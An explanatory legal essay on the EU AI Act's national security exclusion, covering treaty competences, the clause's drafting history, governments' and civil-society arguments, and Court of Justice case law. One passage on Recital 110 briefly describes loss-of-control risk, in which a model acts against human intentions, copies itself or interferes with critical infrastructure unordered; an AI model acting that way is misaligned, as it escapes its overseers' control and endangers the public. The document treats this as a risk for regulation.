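# The national security exclusion in the EU AI Act and who in Europe is responsible for security threats from frontier AI

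## How the EU treaties divide responsibility for security

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since August 2024 and applies in all 27 member states. It does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, largely because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. The Act does place duties on the companies that develop the most capable AI models, partly because those models pose a danger to public security. Most of these companies have their headquarters outside Europe, and an attack carried out with the help of their models can hit several countries at once. Which European authority has the power to act depends first on the treaties.

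### The institutions and the limits of their powers

Two treaties of equal legal rank define what the EU may do. The Treaty on European Union (TEU) contains the basic principles and the rules on foreign policy and defence. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) sets out the EU's powers field by field.

The European Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes laws and oversees how they work in practice, and its members may not take instructions from any government. The Council brings together one minister from each member state. It adopts laws jointly with the European Parliament, whose members the citizens elect directly. The Court of Justice decides what the treaties and the laws mean, often because a national court has asked. (The European Council, despite its name, is a separate institution: there the heads of state or government set the general political direction,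 but they pass no laws.)

Under Article 5 TEU, the EU has only the powers, called competences, that the member states have conferred on it in the treaties, and all others stay with the states. These institutions therefore cannot act merely because a problem is serious. The extent of the EU's competence varies by field. Article 4 TFEU lists fields where the EU and the states share competence, including the internal market, energy, transport and the "area of freedom, security and justice", the treaties' name for common policy on borders, migration, policing and the courts. On health and civil protection, Article 6 TFEU allows the EU only to support, coordinate or supplement what the states do, and Article 2 TFEU bars it from harmonising national laws in those fields.

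Under the principle of subsidiarity, the EU should act in fields of shared competence only where the member states cannot achieve the aim well enough by themselves. A threat that crosses borders is a good argument that they cannot. This argument supports using a power the EU already has, but it does not give the EU a new one.

### What the treaties say about security

The central provision, Article 4(2) TEU, requires the EU to respect the essential functions of the state, including protecting its territorial integrity and maintaining law and order, and provides that "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". For example, a national government decides which suspected foreign agents its domestic intelligence service watches and how many officers the service employs. The Commission cannot give the service orders, and the Council cannot vote on its targets. The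 treaty does not define national security, but the Court of Justice has since developed a test that a government's bare assertion does not satisfy.

Under Article 72 TFEU, EU policy on borders, policing and justice must not affect the member states' responsibility for law and order and for internal security. For example, when police seal off a railway station after a bomb threat, national commanders are in charge, even though there are EU laws on police cooperation. Governments have tried to apply this article more broadly, especially in disputes over migration. De Verdelhan (2024), in *Art. 72 TFEU as Seen by the Court of Justice*, reviewed the recent judgments and concluded that the article does not place national measures outside EU law. EU legislators have to leave the states a real possibility of meeting their responsibilities, and in exceptional circumstances a state might, at least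 in theory, depart from an EU rule. A government that invokes Article 72 therefore still has to justify its actions under EU law.

Under Article 73 TFEU, member states may organise cooperation between their national security departments as they see fit. For example, two intelligence services can agree to exchange the names of suspected hackers without needing an EU body to approve or run the arrangement. Outsiders cannot easily learn of such arrangements, and Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, has publicly asked whether and how the services use the article. Cooperation on internal security is more formal. Article 71 TFEU provides for a standing committee within the Council to promote operational cooperation, and EU agencies can take part in its meetings.

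Article 346 TFEU contains two rules. Under the first, no state has to supply information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. A government whose intelligence service has discovered a weakness in widely used software could rely on this rule to keep the details from the Commission. The second rule lets a state take the measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in arms production and trade. Arms exports are the usual example, and the Robert Schuman Foundation's *Arms export controls, European cooperative programmes and Strategic autonomy* (2026) confirms that they remain a national responsibility.

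Meershoek (2022) traces the arms rule to the failure of the European Defence Community in the 1950s, after which the founders of the European Economic Community wrote their military sovereignty into the new treaty. Governments long read the rule as removing the whole defence sector from EU law. Randazzo explains in *Article 346 and the qualified application of EU law to defence* that this reading no longer holds, because under the Court's case law a state must justify each use of the exception, which applies only in exceptional situations. Article 346 also bars national measures on arms from distorting competition in products that have no specifically military purpose. This limit matters for AI because a model on sale to banks, schools and software firms is hard to present as war material.

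Defence has its own chapter in the TEU, Articles 42 to 46. The EU may send civilian and military missions outside its territory, for instance to keep the peace after a civil war or to advise another country's army. Member states supply the soldiers and equipment, and the Council must decide unanimously. Article 42(7) also requires member states to assist each other against armed aggression. Defence is therefore partly an EU matter, but the governments run it together under special rules. They cannot pass legislation in this field, and the Court of Justice has almost no jurisdiction over it.

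A single government can block an EU military mission but not a law on product safety, because an ordinary EU law needs only a qualified majority in the Council. That means at least 55 per cent of the member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

### Why the EU could pass an AI law at all

The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 TFEU, which allows the EU to align national rules so that the internal market works. The Act's recitals, the numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, set out the reasoning. According to the third recital, some member states had begun to explore their own AI rules. If those rules diverged, the market could fragment and companies could no longer be certain what the law required of them, so the EU should lay down uniform obligations. A second legal basis, Article 16 TFEU on personal data, supports only a few specific provisions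 on police use of AI, such as remote biometric identification. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, also relied on Article 114 and left the national security exclusion unchanged.

Because of this legal basis, the Act regulates products and those who make, sell or use them. It applies to a California company that offers a model on the European market, much as European toy safety rules apply to a foreign manufacturer that sells toys there. According to Recital 97, the duties on general-purpose models begin once the developer has placed the model on the European market.

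Article 114 TFEU, the EU's power to legislate for the internal market, can support a good deal of public protection, according to *The role of Article 114 TFEU in balancing fundamental rights* (2025). The paper describes a shift from merely easing trade to building a "common regulated market" that includes public-interest aims, above all fundamental rights. Even on this broad reading, Article 114 gives the Commission no police officers or intelligence service, and no say in how an army uses AI.

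One declared purpose of the AI Act is to stop member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act itself allows it. A government worried about the security of an AI product therefore cannot simply write its own product law. Member states remain responsible for national security but have given up part of their freedom to regulate products that may threaten it.

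### One attack, several kinds of security

Four overlapping terms recur in this field. National security means the protection of the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. Public security is wider. It includes protection against crime and serious disturbance, and EU law applies to it. For example, the AI Act covers AI systems for law enforcement, and it counts preventing threats to public security as part of law enforcement. Internal security, the term in Articles 71 and 72 TFEU, means order and safety inside the territory. In practice, it covers much of the same police work as public security. Defence is protection against armed attack, mainly by the armed forces.

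If criminals encrypt a hospital's patient records and demand a ransom, doctors may have to cancel operations and ambulances may have to drive to the next town. Keeping patients alive is a matter of health and civil protection, where the EU can only support the national authorities. The police investigation falls under public security, where the EU can go further by bringing national criminal laws closer together and organising cooperation between police forces. Such cooperation helps if the attackers' server is in another member state. If the authorities have to keep order outside overcrowded emergency rooms, they exercise the responsibility for internal security that Article 72 protects.

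Some days later the intelligence service concludes that the intruders work for a foreign government and have also entered the power grid's networks. The government now treats the attack as a national security matter. It decides what to tell its neighbours and may keep sensitive findings from the Commission. If the attack turns out to be part of an armed aggression, the EU's defence rules also apply. The Council must then act unanimously, and the government may call on other member states for assistance under Article 42(7).

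The attackers in this example may also have used a commercial AI model to help them break in. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, would then be responsible for checking whether the developer had tested and secured the model properly, which is a matter of internal-market law. All these responsibilities apply at the same time. The police continue their criminal investigation even if the intelligence service takes an interest, and the developer is still bound by its duties if the attacker was a foreign state.

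### Models, systems and why they are a security matter

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform many different tasks and that developers can build into many different products. An AI system is a working product that infers from its input how to produce predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. A model is a component that becomes a system only when other parts are added, such as a user interface. A chatbot, for example, is a system built on a large language model.

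Laws such as the AI Act assign different duties to the providers of AI models and the providers of AI systems. The distinction also matters for security, because the national security exclusion is written for systems, whereas the Act's rules on large-scale dangers apply to models. It can seem pedantic, and engineers do not always observe it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the word "model" fits today's large language models badly, since it is not obvious what they are models of.

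A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The Act has no such category, and its nearest equivalent is the general-purpose model with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, can spread widely through products built on the model, and has a significant effect on the EU market because of the model's reach or because of harm to, for example, public health, safety or public security. The definition refers to public security but not national security, which keeps it within the EU's competence.

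Recital 110 gives the reasons for concern. One is cyberattack, because a model that quickly finds security flaws in software and writes the code to exploit them reduces the time and skill an attacker needs. Another is that a model can make it easier to develop or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for instance by supplying expertise that a person lacks. The recital also covers loss of control, where a model acts against human intentions, copies itself or interferes with critical infrastructure without anybody having ordered it to. Security law built around adversaries fits that last case poorly, because there may be no criminal or hostile state to pursue.

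Much of this capability is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military or security uses. A hospital's technicians can use a flaw-finding model to repair their network before anyone attacks it. A criminal can use the same model to attack the hospital, and an intelligence service can use it to break into a foreign ministry's network. The AI Act treats dual-use systems according to their purpose. Under Recital 24, a system that a company sells for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, but an army's use of that system for defence falls outside it.

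### Four tasks

Responsibility for a threat from a frontier model consists of four tasks, and nothing in the treaties requires one authority to perform them all.

Setting rules that oblige developers to do something, such as test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, requires a power to legislate. The EU has such a power over the internal market.

Assessing a model means finding out what it can do, such as whether it can break into a hospital's record system without expert help. Legal power is of limited use for this without access to the model and people who know how to test it. Some of the necessary knowledge, about weapons or methods of intrusion, is secret and held by national services. An authority can be equipped to assess a model but have no power over its developer, or the reverse.

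To serve as a warning, the results of a model assessment must reach those at risk in time, such as a hospital, the company that wrote its software, and neighbouring governments. The assessor may have no duty to share them, and Article 346 allows a state to withhold information it considers vital to its security.

Responding to an attack means stopping it, restoring services and pursuing the attackers. The member states' police forces, intelligence services and armies do most of this work, and the EU mainly coordinates and supports them. An authority can also respond by making the developer restrict a model or take it off the market. Because this is a measure against a product, the power to order it has to come from the AI Act, even though pursuing the attackers remains a national responsibility.

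## What Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes, and how it came to be written

Article 2(3) excludes military, defence and national security matters from the AI Act. Governments and the European Parliament argued over its three sentences until the last round of negotiations in December 2023, and the amendments of July 2026 did not change them. *Article 2 Scope*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article, prints them with Recital 24, which explains how to apply them.

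### The provision, clause by clause

Under the first sentence of Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to "areas outside the scope of Union law". This adds little, since the EU could not legislate in those areas anyway, and the Act does not list them. The sentence also protects the member states' competences concerning national security, "regardless of the type of entity" to which a state has entrusted the work. If an intelligence service hires a software firm to sift intercepted messages, the firm's work for the service is treated in the same way as that of the service's own officers. Whether this fits the case law of the Court of Justice is disputed.

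The second sentence, which matters most in practice, removes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far as" someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The closest thing to an official reading is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), which cover the exclusion in a few pages. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively.

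According to the guidelines, a company places a system on the market when it first supplies it in the EU in the course of business, whether for money or free of charge. Online access counts as supply. Putting a system into service means supplying it to a customer for first use, or building it in-house and starting to use it. The Act does not define "use", but the Commission interprets it broadly as any deployment after the system has been placed on the market or put into service. The exclusion therefore applies whether an intelligence service buys its software or writes its own.

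Recital 24 suggests that the word "exclusively" applies separately to each sale and each use, although the word alone could mean that a product loses the exclusion for good once anyone uses it for another purpose. For example, if an army uses a commercial translation program to read captured documents, that use falls outside the Act, even though the program's maker also sells it to tourists and has to meet whatever duties the Act attaches to that business. The words "in so far" support this reading, because they allow the same product to be inside the Act for one organisation and outside it for another.

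The third sentence exempts systems that nobody has placed on the market or put into service in the EU, if their output is used there only for military, defence or national security purposes. Normally the Act applies to such systems when their output is used in the EU, so that European companies cannot avoid it by sending the work abroad. Under the exemption, a European intelligence service can, for example, buy a list of suspicious ship movements that an American firm's system has compiled in Virginia, and neither the service nor the firm has duties under the Act.

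Recital 24 justifies the exclusions for defence and national security separately, though both justifications start from Article 4(2) TEU. For defence, it adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force and other military activities. For national security, it cites the operational needs of national security activities and the national rules that govern them. A targeting system outside the AI Act is therefore still subject to the law of armed conflict, which applies to every member state, while an intelligence service's surveillance system is subject mainly to its own country's rules, which vary a good deal.

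The exclusion depends on the purpose of the AI system, not on the organisation using it. The European Commission therefore treats ordinary police work as covered by the Act, along with the activities of Europol and of Frontex, the EU's border agency.

### One system, four customers

Suppose a company in the EU develops software that identifies people in camera footage by their faces. Its first customer is an army, which uses the software on drone footage. The company designed and sold the software only for this military use, so the Act does not apply to it, and neither the company nor the army has any duties under the Act for it.

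Next, an intelligence service buys the software to watch for suspected foreign agents at railway stations. The purpose has changed from defence to national security, but both are excluded, so the Act still does not apply. The service could also hire a private operator to run the system. In a nearly identical example in the guidelines, an operator that uses live facial recognition to gather intelligence for a national intelligence agency is outside the Act. If the police used the same cameras to look for thieves, one of the Act's prohibitions would apply.

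The third customer is the border police, who want to identify smugglers. This is law enforcement, so the Act applies. The company is now selling one system for both excluded and non-excluded purposes. It must ensure that the system complies because it is the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market. The border police also have duties as the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority.

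The answer changes if the border police do not buy the software but borrow the intelligence service's copy. Under Recital 24, the organisation that uses a system for a new, non-excluded purpose should ensure that it complies, even if the use is only temporary. The guidelines add that it must check this before it starts. A recital cannot create a duty by itself, but Article 25 of the Act probably fills the gap. Under that article, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in such a way that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. ("High-risk" is the Act's category for systems that it permits only under strict requirements, for instance on data quality and human oversight.)

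The border police might find these duties hard to meet. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* points out that developers may have trained a military system on classified or operationally biased data, which would violate the requirements for civilian systems. The system would also not have gone through the conformity assessment, in which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the requirements. A police force that receives the finished software can hardly fix either problem afterwards.

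The border police probably could not avoid the Act just by declaring that they are looking for terrorists. Terrorism can threaten national security, and the Court's definition of national security mentions it. But the Act itself regulates when police may use live facial recognition to prevent a terrorist attack, and those rules would be pointless if all counter-terrorism fell outside the Act. A claim of national security is more plausible if the intelligence service has tasked the border police with a specific operation, but the text gives no clear answer in such mixed cases.

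The last customer is a shopping centre that wants to recognise known shoplifters. The company is again the provider, and the centre's operator is the deployer. The ban on live facial recognition in public places covers only law enforcement, so it would not normally stop the centre's own security staff. But the system would probably count as high-risk, and data protection law also applies. None of this affects the army's use of the software.

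Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, expects that companies with both security and other customers will have to develop at least two systems, one that complies with the Act and one that does not (*The AI Act National Security Exception*, Verfassungsblog, 2024). The Act does not require this, since a company can sell the compliant version to everyone. A second version makes sense only if the security customers want something the Act forbids, or if compliance is expensive. Vogiatzoglou also doubts that systems built solely for national security would be profitable.

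### The exclusion does not mention models

The second and third sentences of Article 2(3) refer only to AI systems. Two other exclusions in Article 2, for scientific research and for development work before release, refer to "AI systems or AI models". Since the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, this difference in wording could have legal consequences.

The drafting history partly explains why Article 2(3) does not mention models. When the governments first added national security to the exclusion in November 2021, their draft contained no duties for general-purpose AI. Their December 2022 position included some, but still referred to general-purpose systems. The rules on models were among the last issues the negotiators settled. By November 2023 they had already added the word "models" to the research exclusion, but they never added it to Article 2(3). This may have been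 an oversight, or it may have been deliberate, because a general-purpose model is by definition suited to many purposes and "exclusively for defence" describes it poorly.

A company might train a general-purpose model and supply it only to one defence ministry. On a literal reading, the company has supplied a model in the EU in the course of business, and the exclusion for systems does not apply. It would then have the same duty to provide documentation to the AI Office as any other provider of such a model.

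There are good arguments against this result. The first sentence of Article 2(3) is not limited to systems and protects the states' national security competences against the whole Act, including its rules on models. It does not mention defence, so the ministry would have to show that national security is at stake or that the matter lies outside EU law. It would also be odd if the ministry's finished tool fell outside the Act while the Commission could demand technical details of the model inside it. For a model made solely for the state, this second reading seems better. No court has decided the point, and the Commission's guidelines do not address it because they concern prohibited uses of systems.

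If the company also sells the model to banks and software firms, it has the duties of a model provider because of that civilian business, and the sale to the ministry does not remove them. The ministry's own use for defence remains excluded from the Act. Article 2(3) therefore gives little relief to a developer whose frontier model is on general sale in Europe, even if armies and intelligence services are among its customers.

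A model that its developer uses only internally may fall outside the Act for a reason unrelated to national security. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. If the developer finishes the model but keeps it for its own staff, no sale or release triggers the duties. For the model to stay outside the Act, Recital 97 also requires that it serve purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and that its use not affect people's rights. A developer that runs its customer service on an unreleased model could therefore come under the Act, but one that uses such a model in California to write research code probably would not, even if the model has dangerous capabilities.

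### How the exclusion grew

The Commission's draft of 21 April 2021 contained a one-sentence exclusion for AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" and did not mention national security. According to a recital, the military exclusion was meant only for uses that fall under the EU's common foreign and security policy.

In October 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that EU law can apply when a state obliges private companies to help protect national security. According to Vogiatzoglou, the governments responded in 2021 with a broader exception, covering both public and private bodies, in the proposed ePrivacy Regulation, a law on the confidentiality of electronic communications. She says the AI Act later adopted this exception almost word for word.

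Slovenia, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2021, brought national security into the AI Act. Its compromise text of 29 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), excluded systems "developed or used exclusively for military or national security purposes" and cited Article 4(2) TEU as the reason. (The Council's later drafts have the same title, so only their dates distinguish them.)

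France and then the Czech Republic chaired the Council of the EU in 2022. The Council's resulting *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) went further than the Slovenian text by dropping the word "exclusively", adding defence, and applying the exclusion to any type of entity. It also contained a recital almost identical to today's Recital 24. The member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 18 November 2022, and the ministers adopted it on 6 December.

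Parliament's position, adopted on 14 June 2023, left the Commission's sentence unchanged and so would have excluded only military purposes. Spain, which chaired the Council in the negotiations that followed, had to find wording that both sides could accept. In September it suggested adjusting the text slightly to match the Data Act, another recent EU law (Council of the EU note, 25 September 2023). Talks on the AI Act's scope in early October produced no agreement.

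Spain then tried to divide the clause in two. According to the Council of the EU's note of 24 November 2023, Parliament appeared to have "no flexibility" to accept the governments' version. The first part of Spain's text protected the member states' competences concerning "public security or national security". The second part excluded military and defence activities outright, but no longer excluded national security. To keep an intelligence service's software outside the Act, a government would have had to argue that applying the Act to it interfered with the member state's competence.

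The last round of talks began on 6 December 2023 and ended in a political agreement. The final text kept Spain's division into two parts but changed both. The first part no longer mentions public security, so ordinary police work stays within the Act. The second mentions national security again, as the governments had wanted, and restores the word "exclusively", which they had deleted a year earlier. Recital 24 still follows the governments' 2022 draft, and its opening sentence lacks that word, which is partly why the recital and the article are hard to read together.

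### What the leaked documents show about France

*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), an investigation by the cross-border reporting team Investigate Europe, draws on more than 100 documents from the ambassadors' closed meetings and on interviews with people who took part in the negotiations. According to the minutes of 18 November 2022, the French representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Eight other governments backed France at a later meeting: Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden. An unnamed source in Parliament called the dispute one of the toughest of the negotiations and admitted that Parliament had lost it.

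The documents also show France pressing for more freedom for the police. In a paper of 24 November 2023, it asked to keep the option of searching for people by visible signs of a religious belief or political opinion, such as a badge, if they were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. Nine days earlier, its delegation had warned that companies might otherwise move to regions where fundamental rights played no role. These demands concerned the Act's prohibitions, which apply to police work within the Act's scope. The investigation does not always distinguish them from the national security exclusion.

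France was the exclusion's most determined defender, but the documents do not show that it imposed the clause on the others. Slovenia had proposed excluding national security a year before the French remark, and all 27 ambassadors approved the text on the day of that remark. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* also attributed the exemptions to the wishes of several member states.

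Maggiore and colleagues go too far when they also conclude that police with national security concerns could now freely use AI to monitor climate demonstrations. Keeping order at a demonstration is normally a matter of public security, to which the Act applies, and a police force cannot change that by calling it national security. The more realistic worry is that a government wrongly invokes national security and nobody finds out.

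### The governments' case

The governments have explained the exclusion mainly in Council papers and in Recital 24, and the French government did not answer the journalists' questions. Their first argument is that the treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so an EU law on products has to respect this. Spain wrote in a note of November 2023 that it was "imperative" to spell out the exception, because doubts about its exact content might persist. A government that buys software for its intelligence service could otherwise learn only years later, in court, whether EU rules applied to the purchase.

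The second argument concerns secrecy, because the Act's rules for high-risk systems rely heavily on disclosure. Providers must write technical documentation, authorities can ask to see it, and many public bodies must register the systems they use in an EU database. An intelligence service that revealed which faces or voices its software can recognise would help the people it is watching. The negotiators agreed on a non-public section of the database for the police, but registering there would still require an intelligence service to describe its tools to officials outside its chain of command.

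Supporters can also point out that exclusion from the AI Act does not make a use of AI legal. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer who is very critical of the state's use of algorithms, told Maggiore and colleagues that the exemptions would have little effect in practice, because national constitutions and other laws still protect fundamental rights. Vogiatzoglou adds that EU data protection law can continue to apply, for example when an intelligence service's system analyses data that an internet provider first collected.

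The argument from secrecy is the strongest of these. The argument from the treaties supports less of the exclusion than it seems to. If Article 4(2) TEU already keeps the EU out of national security, the first sentence of the exclusion would have been enough. The second sentence also exempts private suppliers from product rules that the EU has the power to make, which was a political choice.

### The civil-society case

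The most detailed early criticism came from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a legal organisation in The Hague. Seven other groups, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, endorsed its paper *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), which responded to the Slovenian draft. The paper chiefly argues that the Act sets minimum requirements for products, mostly that they be accurate, robust and secure, and does not regulate national security policy. A government could carry out any surveillance its own laws allow and still use software that meets these requirements. Exempting the software means that the least reliable products may end up being used where mistakes do the most harm.

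ECNL also argued that nobody can say in advance which technology serves only national security, because developers do not build one product for investigating a drug gang and another for a bomb threat. Its main example was Pegasus, the spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Pegasus was nominally for national security, but authorities allegedly used it for law enforcement too, and abuses followed in many countries. ECNL feared that governments would cite national security to revive banned practices, such as live facial recognition in public places.

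It therefore proposed that the military exclusion cover only operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy. It also proposed that there be no blanket exclusion for national security, and that governments have to show in each case that an exemption was strictly necessary and proportionate. The first proposal was too narrow, since most of what a national army does, from training to guarding its own bases, is not an EU operation. The second would have addressed the concern about abuse more directly, but it would also have made intelligence services justify individual tools to outsiders, which the governments wanted to avoid.

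The final text settles some of ECNL's questions. It clearly excludes systems that a company develops on its own initiative and sells only to armies, and it clearly brings a system back under the Act if the system is reused for civilian purposes. It is still unclear whether the use of facial recognition by civilian staff on an EU peacekeeping mission counts as a defence purpose.

Statewatch's *Automating Authority* treats the exclusion as one exemption among many. Others benefit police and border authorities, including a transition period until the end of 2030 for the EU's large migration and police databases, and secrecy about which systems the authorities use. The report attributes part of this to lobbying by the police. According to one internal document, an informal group of senior officers, the European Clearing Board, was responsible for "important changes in the Council position". Statewatch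 argues that the exemptions together leave the people most exposed to these systems, often migrants and minorities, with the least protection under the Act. It is more cautious than some other critics about national security, and expects the exclusion to be complicated in practice and the Court to have the final say.

Critics and governments disagree most about who should check a claim of national security. Until a case reaches the Court, the Commission and national authorities have to do it, and Vogiatzoglou expects the national authorities to differ considerably from country to country. Ekker answers that other laws still apply, but someone has to invoke them. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told the journalists that oversight usually begins only after a violation, and that the people affected are often in no position to complain. They cannot complain, for example,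 if they do not know that an intelligence service's software has singled them out.

### The Council of Europe's version

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, concluded its own AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, in 2024. Under Article 3, a state need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, and the treaty does not cover national defence at all.

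The convention's exemption is broader than the AI Act's in one respect, because an activity only has to be related to protecting national security, not exclusively for that purpose. But unlike the AI Act, the convention requires exempted activities to comply with international law, including human rights law, and to respect democratic institutions. Its explanatory report names the European Convention on Human Rights among the obligations that continue to apply.

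Vogiatzoglou argues on Verfassungsblog that the Council of Europe had less reason than the EU to make such an exception, because the European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security from its scope. Every EU member state is a party to that Convention, so a person whom an intelligence service has watched with the help of AI can rely on it against the state, even where the AI Act does not apply.

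## The Court's limits on national security claims, and Hungary's facial recognition as a test

The exclusion applies only when a government is really dealing with national security, and the Court of Justice has limited when a government can claim that it is. None of the judgments concerns the AI Act, and the most important ones are about telephone and internet records. Hungary provided a practical test in 2025, when its parliament let the police use facial recognition against people at banned Pride marches. The Hungarian government justified the law as child protection and did not cite national security, but another government might do so for a similar law.

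### Phone records for the security services

French law required telephone and internet companies to keep data on all their customers for a year. The data showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they had said. Intelligence services could demand these records and make the companies run algorithms on their traffic to look for patterns that might reveal a terrorist. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights association, and several non-profit internet providers challenged the rules before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. In Belgium, bar associations challenged a similar law. The French and Belgian courts both asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allowed such rules.

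A British case, Privacy International, went further. Under a 1984 act, ministers had ordered telecoms companies to send their customers' records in bulk to the intelligence agencies, which searched them. The Court decided the French, Belgian and British cases on 6 October 2020.

Several governments argued that EU law did not apply because the ePrivacy Directive, the EU law on confidential communications, excludes state activities concerning defence and state security. In paragraphs 102 to 104 of La Quadrature du Net, the Court held that this depends on who handles the data. If a state obliges a company to keep or hand over its customers' data, the directive applies because it regulates how companies process that data. If the state intercepts communications itself and imposes no duties on companies, the directive does not apply, and the limits come mainly from national law and the European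 Convention on Human Rights.

The Court also held that Article 4(2) TEU does not exempt a national measure from EU law merely because the measure's purpose is to protect national security.

The governments therefore had to justify their rules under the directive. The judgment in the British case, excerpted in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-623/17 / Judgment*, says that users may in principle expect their communications to remain anonymous and unrecorded unless they have agreed otherwise. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), states may not make companies keep or transmit everybody's data indiscriminately, either to fight crime in general or to safeguard national security, but the rules are less strict for a state that faces a serious threat to its national security.

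### What makes something a threat to national security

The Court then had to define such a threat. The usual definition of national security comes from paragraph 135 and includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures, such as terrorism. In paragraph 136, the Court adds that these threats differ in nature and particular seriousness from the general risk of tensions or disturbances, even serious ones, that affect public security.

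Under paragraph 137, a state may order companies to keep everybody's data only if it has solid grounds for believing that it faces such a threat and the threat is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The order must be limited in time, and a court or an independent authority must be able to review it and make a binding decision.

Governments soon tested the boundary between national and public security. In An Garda Síochána (2022), a man convicted of murder in Ireland challenged the phone records that had helped convict him. The Commission suggested that the Court could treat particularly serious crime like a threat to national security. The Court refused because this would create an intermediate category in which police had the wider powers reserved for national security. Later that year, it applied the same reasoning to a German data retention law in SpaceNet. Prabu and Wisniak (2026) point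 out in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* that SpaceNet requires "sufficiently concrete circumstances" to have arisen before a state can rely on a threat to national security.

The Court had already dealt with blanket claims in April 2020, in Commission v Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. The three governments had failed to carry out an EU decision to relocate asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states. Poland and Hungary cited Article 72 TFEU, on internal security, and the Court held that a government must prove it needs to rely on that article. The relocation decision already allowed a state to reject a particular applicant whom it had good reason to consider dangerous, but not to refuse everyone as a precaution without examining individual cases.

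These rulings explain who has to prove what more clearly than they explain where national security begins. In her article on Verfassungsblog, Vogiatzoglou notes that EU law defines public security much as it does national security, as protection against serious threats to fundamental interests of society, including the functioning of institutions and the survival of the population. She sees timing as the main difference, since a threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, whereas the risk to public security is general and permanent. A company selling an AI system can hardly know in advance which kind of threat its customer will face.

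National courts can also interpret the Court's limits in their government's favour. The French case returned to the Conseil d'État, which found in April 2021 that the threat to France was serious enough to justify keeping everybody's data, provided that the government regularly reassessed the threat. The government has since issued one-year orders and renewed them more than once, so this emergency power may in practice become permanent.

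France has also extended its algorithms from terrorism to foreign interference, under an experimental scheme adopted in 2024. Prabu and Wisniak quote the French parliament's intelligence committee, which called foreign interference an "omnipresent and lasting threat". That description fits poorly with a national security claim, because it sounds much like the general and permanent risk that the Court's case law assigns to public security. Foreign interference can endanger a state, but the government would have to point to a more specific threat.

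### Whether the exclusion contradicts the case law

Vogiatzoglou argues that the national security exclusion in Article 2(3) of the AI Act disregards the distinction the Court drew in 2020, because it also covers private firms. On her reading, only purely governmental activity is exempt from EU law, so EU law applies when a state involves a private company. She adds that the Court's case law is part of EU primary law, which ranks above the AI Act. The Court could therefore realign the Act's scope with its earlier rulings if a case reached it.

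However, the Court was interpreting a particular law, the ePrivacy Directive. It held that the directive covers companies required to process data for the state, not that every EU law must cover every company working for an intelligence service. The EU legislature did not have to regulate AI at all, so it could presumably regulate AI for some purposes and not others.

The 2020 judgments themselves support this reply. In 2006, the Court had ruled that airlines' transfers of passenger data to the American authorities fell outside the EU's 1995 data protection directive, even though private companies carried them out. The Court did not overrule that decision in 2020. It explained that the 1995 directive had excluded processing for state security regardless of who carried it out, while the ePrivacy Directive required a distinction based on who did. The legislature can therefore write an exclusion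 that covers private companies, and the wording of Article 2(3) is explicit.

The two situations also differ in substance. The telecoms companies were required to hand over data about customers who had not agreed to surveillance, whereas a software firm that sells an analysis tool to an intelligence service does so willingly. Applying the AI Act to that firm would mean regulating the quality of its product, which is a sensible aim, but La Quadrature du Net does not require it.

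Vogiatzoglou's argument probably does not show that the exclusion is invalid, but the case law still limits how governments can use it. "National security" in Article 2(3) refers to the same responsibility as in Article 4(2) TEU, which the Court, not each government, has defined. The threat may also have to be present or foreseeable, but this is less certain. The Court imposed that condition on a severe measure, the retention of a whole population's data, and intelligence services do much legitimate work, such as vetting their own staff, without an acute threat. Prabu and Wisniak also treat it as an open question how far rulings on electronic communications extend to AI.

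### What still applies outside the AI Act

The AI Act leaves the EU's data protection laws untouched. These are mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Law Enforcement Directive for police and prosecutors, and the ePrivacy Directive. The GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive also exclude national security activities. But according to Vogiatzoglou, the Court's case law limits this exclusion to purely governmental processing, so it does not cover data that an internet provider or a police force first collected.

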